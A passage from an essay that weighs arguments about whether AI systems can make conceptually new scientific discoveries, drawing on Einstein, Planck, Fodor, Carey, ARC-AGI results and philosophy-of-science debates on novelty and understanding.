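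Resolving a contradiction is still much harder than noticing it, and imagining a fall helped Einstein resolve one. It is less clear that a discoverer needs a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* recounts a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by a largely deductive route. Einstein couldn't have taken that route in 1907, because Feynman started from both special relativity and quantum field theory, and quantum field theory didn't exist yet. But Feynman's derivation shows that imagining a fall isn't the only way to arrive at the theory.

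### Does a mistake have to hurt?

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* gives a counterexample of its own. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. He worked with equations and did not need to imagine a bodily sensation.

The paper offers a different explanation of what machines lack. It proposes that a system can invent a truly new principle only if its computation uses more energy as its error grows. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy, and in this account an error that large forced Planck to give up a basic assumption. A language model uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one, so nothing forces it to abandon a bad rule.

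The history does not fit this very well. Planck first found a formula that matched measurements of the radiation, then looked for a theory to explain it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* lists his early formula among equations that fitted the data before anyone had a principle to explain them. Physicists did not begin to call the infinite energy the "ultraviolet catastrophe" until 1911.

The paper's mathematical argument about *entropy* also has a gap. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Once the weights and temperature are fixed, the text so far completely determines the entropy. The paper concludes that entropy cannot depend on whether that text is familiar or calls for reasoning beyond the training data. This doesn't follow, because entropy could still vary with familiarity, just as rare words tend to be longer than common ones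 even though a word's letters completely determine its length.

The experiments it cites are more informative. A model with 70 billion parameters answered every question correctly when it had to recall established physics, but only 17% when it had to reason well outside its likely training data, and its entropy hardly changed. This is another case where confidence did not reflect accuracy under distribution shift. But the model had fixed weights and got no feedback. During training, errors change a model's weights, and a failed experiment can change what an agent does next.

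Both papers also propose ways to remove the limit. Zahavy suggests simulated worlds in which an AI system could act and see the results. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* suggests hardware that uses more energy to correct larger errors, though nobody has tested whether this would help a system invent hypotheses. If either proposal works, equipment can remove the limit, so it doesn't differ in kind from the limits of people.

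### How far have machines got?

Zahavy accepts that one existing test, ARC-AGI, requires a logical leap of this type. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the hidden rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Felin and Holweg also cited the original ARC in 2024 as a test of whether AI can solve new problems. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Mowshowitz quotes a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Models can therefore infer unfamiliar rules from very few examples, although Zahavy points out that somebody else has already chosen the puzzle.

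*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests another part of the leap, which is giving up the answer that comes most naturally. Several models could do this when the stated constraints ruled out their usual answer. The researchers supplied those constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out which ones a new theory should meet.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* sorts discoveries in physics into three rough categories. The table gives some of its examples.

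| Type of discovery | By people | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | Transistors | Protein folding, weather prediction |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New mathematical framework | Calculus | ? |

The question mark is in the original. According to the paper, AI has recently moved away from the last row, because the most celebrated systems predict well without giving an explicit theory. The paper attributes this to what people have chosen to build, and treats the missing skill of asking the right questions and inventing principles as one that AI systems could acquire.

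The mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 don't clearly fill the empty cell, since the most famous of them answered questions that people had posed long before. But an empty cell is weak evidence of a difference in kind, because almost no individual person has invented a mathematical framework either. Comparing machines with humanity as a whole again sets a few years of capable AI systems against centuries of work by millions of people.

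### Can any learner acquire a stronger concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument, which would limit even a machine with a laboratory. As Zeng and colleagues explain it, Fodor was arguing against the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children move through stages, each with a more powerful logic than the last. Fodor thought this was impossible because a learner must form a hypothesis about what a new concept is before learning it. If the learner can state that hypothesis using concepts it already has, the new concept adds no power, and if it can't, it has no hypothesis to test.

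Suppose, for example, that a learner can build ideas only by joining simple ones with "and" and "or". It can form "rain and wind" or "rain or wind". Changing one simple idea from false to true can never change such a combination from true to false. But "not rain" changes from true to false when it starts to rain, so the learner can never form that idea, however many dry days it observes.

If Fodor's argument is sound, it applies to every learner that works by forming and testing hypotheses, including children. People would then have to be born with the materials for all their concepts, or get some of them by a process other than learning. Engineers could likewise build "not" into a machine. So the argument gives no reason to think machines are worse off than people.

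It may not limit modern systems much in practice either, because language models can write programs, and a general programming language can express any rule a computer could follow. They usually struggle to find the right rule among those they could express.

The psychologist Susan Carey gave a different answer in her theory of *bootstrapping*, which Zeng and colleagues also describe. In this theory, a learner can start with a symbol whose meaning it doesn't yet know. Many children can recite the numbers up to ten before they can hand over a requested number of toys. They learn to give one, then two, then three, then four. After that they can often manage larger numbers without learning each one separately. The number words start as placeholders in a memorised list, and children gradually learn their meaning from experience.

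A defender of Fodor could object that the last step assumes what it should explain. A child seems to need the idea of "one more" already to see that each word in the list means one more than the word before. Carey's supporters could answer that the child gets this idea from the order of the list. Whichever side is right, the process doesn't obviously need a human learner. A language model also processes symbols before it can use them properly, and in the zero experiment, earlier training on language roughly halved the number of examples the model needed.

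### New discoveries from old labels

A similar worry concerns the concepts that people build into scientific models. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion answers the philosophers of science Ratti and Boge and reconstructs an argument their work shares. A discovery is strongly novel if it changes how scientists conceive of something. According to this argument, a model designed with existing concepts doesn't bring about such a change. Nearly all scientific models use existing concepts, in the labels on their training data or in their inductive biases, so machine learning should rarely if ever produce strong novelty.

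Champion replies that being able to label something is very different from understanding it. For example, researchers trained models to predict where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. The labels record only whether a place had an aftershock. Scientists want to know how the first earthquake is related to the later ones, and the labels don't contain that information, so a model's predictions could still change how scientists understand the relationship. Particle physicists can use even less informative labels, such as "background" and "anomaly", and then look through the anomalies for signs of new particles.

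Halicin also fits this reply, since labels based on the old idea of stopping bacterial growth led researchers to a compound unlike conventional antibiotics. A strong result can also surprise scientists or redirect their research without changing any basic concept, and Champion counts several such results as strongly novel.

In many of these cases, people still have to interpret the results. Champion accepts this and credits the people and machines together, so the reply doesn't show that a machine could change concepts alone. But the original argument would also rule out conceptual change by scientists. They too describe their observations in the concepts they already have, and they have changed those concepts many times.

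### Finding a truth and understanding it

The arguments apply to different systems. The 1633 thought experiment, the claims about entropy and most of the seven differences concern a model that predicts text without tools or feedback. Zahavy's argument about the missing score, Fodor's argument and the argument that Champion answers would also apply to a system that runs experiments. Motivation and value have more to do with understanding and responsibility than with getting answers right.

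Zahavy also appeals to understanding when he compares language models to the "Chinese room". In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging symbols. The person understands neither the questions nor the answers, but Searle assumes the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The thought experiment therefore can't show that a system without understanding would miss any truths.

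Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that people will accept a fluent answer without weighing the reasons for it, and they say that this problem remains even when the answers are accurate and well calibrated. This is a serious concern about how people use AI, but it would apply even if every answer were correct, so it can't show that machines are unable to find truths.

Understanding still has some measurable effects. A radiologist who knows that a classifier relies on notes in the margins of X-rays can predict that it will fail at a hospital where X-rays don't have them. More generally, someone who knows why a rule works can often tell when it will stop working. If models lack this kind of understanding, they should do worse than people when conditions change. Researchers can test how much worse they do and whether more data or feedback closes the gap.

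Responsibility is harder to add in this way. A doctor who signs a wrong diagnosis may have to explain it to the patient or lose their licence. A model faces neither consequence, however accurate it is. Lawmakers and hospitals can decide who answers for a model's mistakes, but that would not change which diagnoses it gets right.
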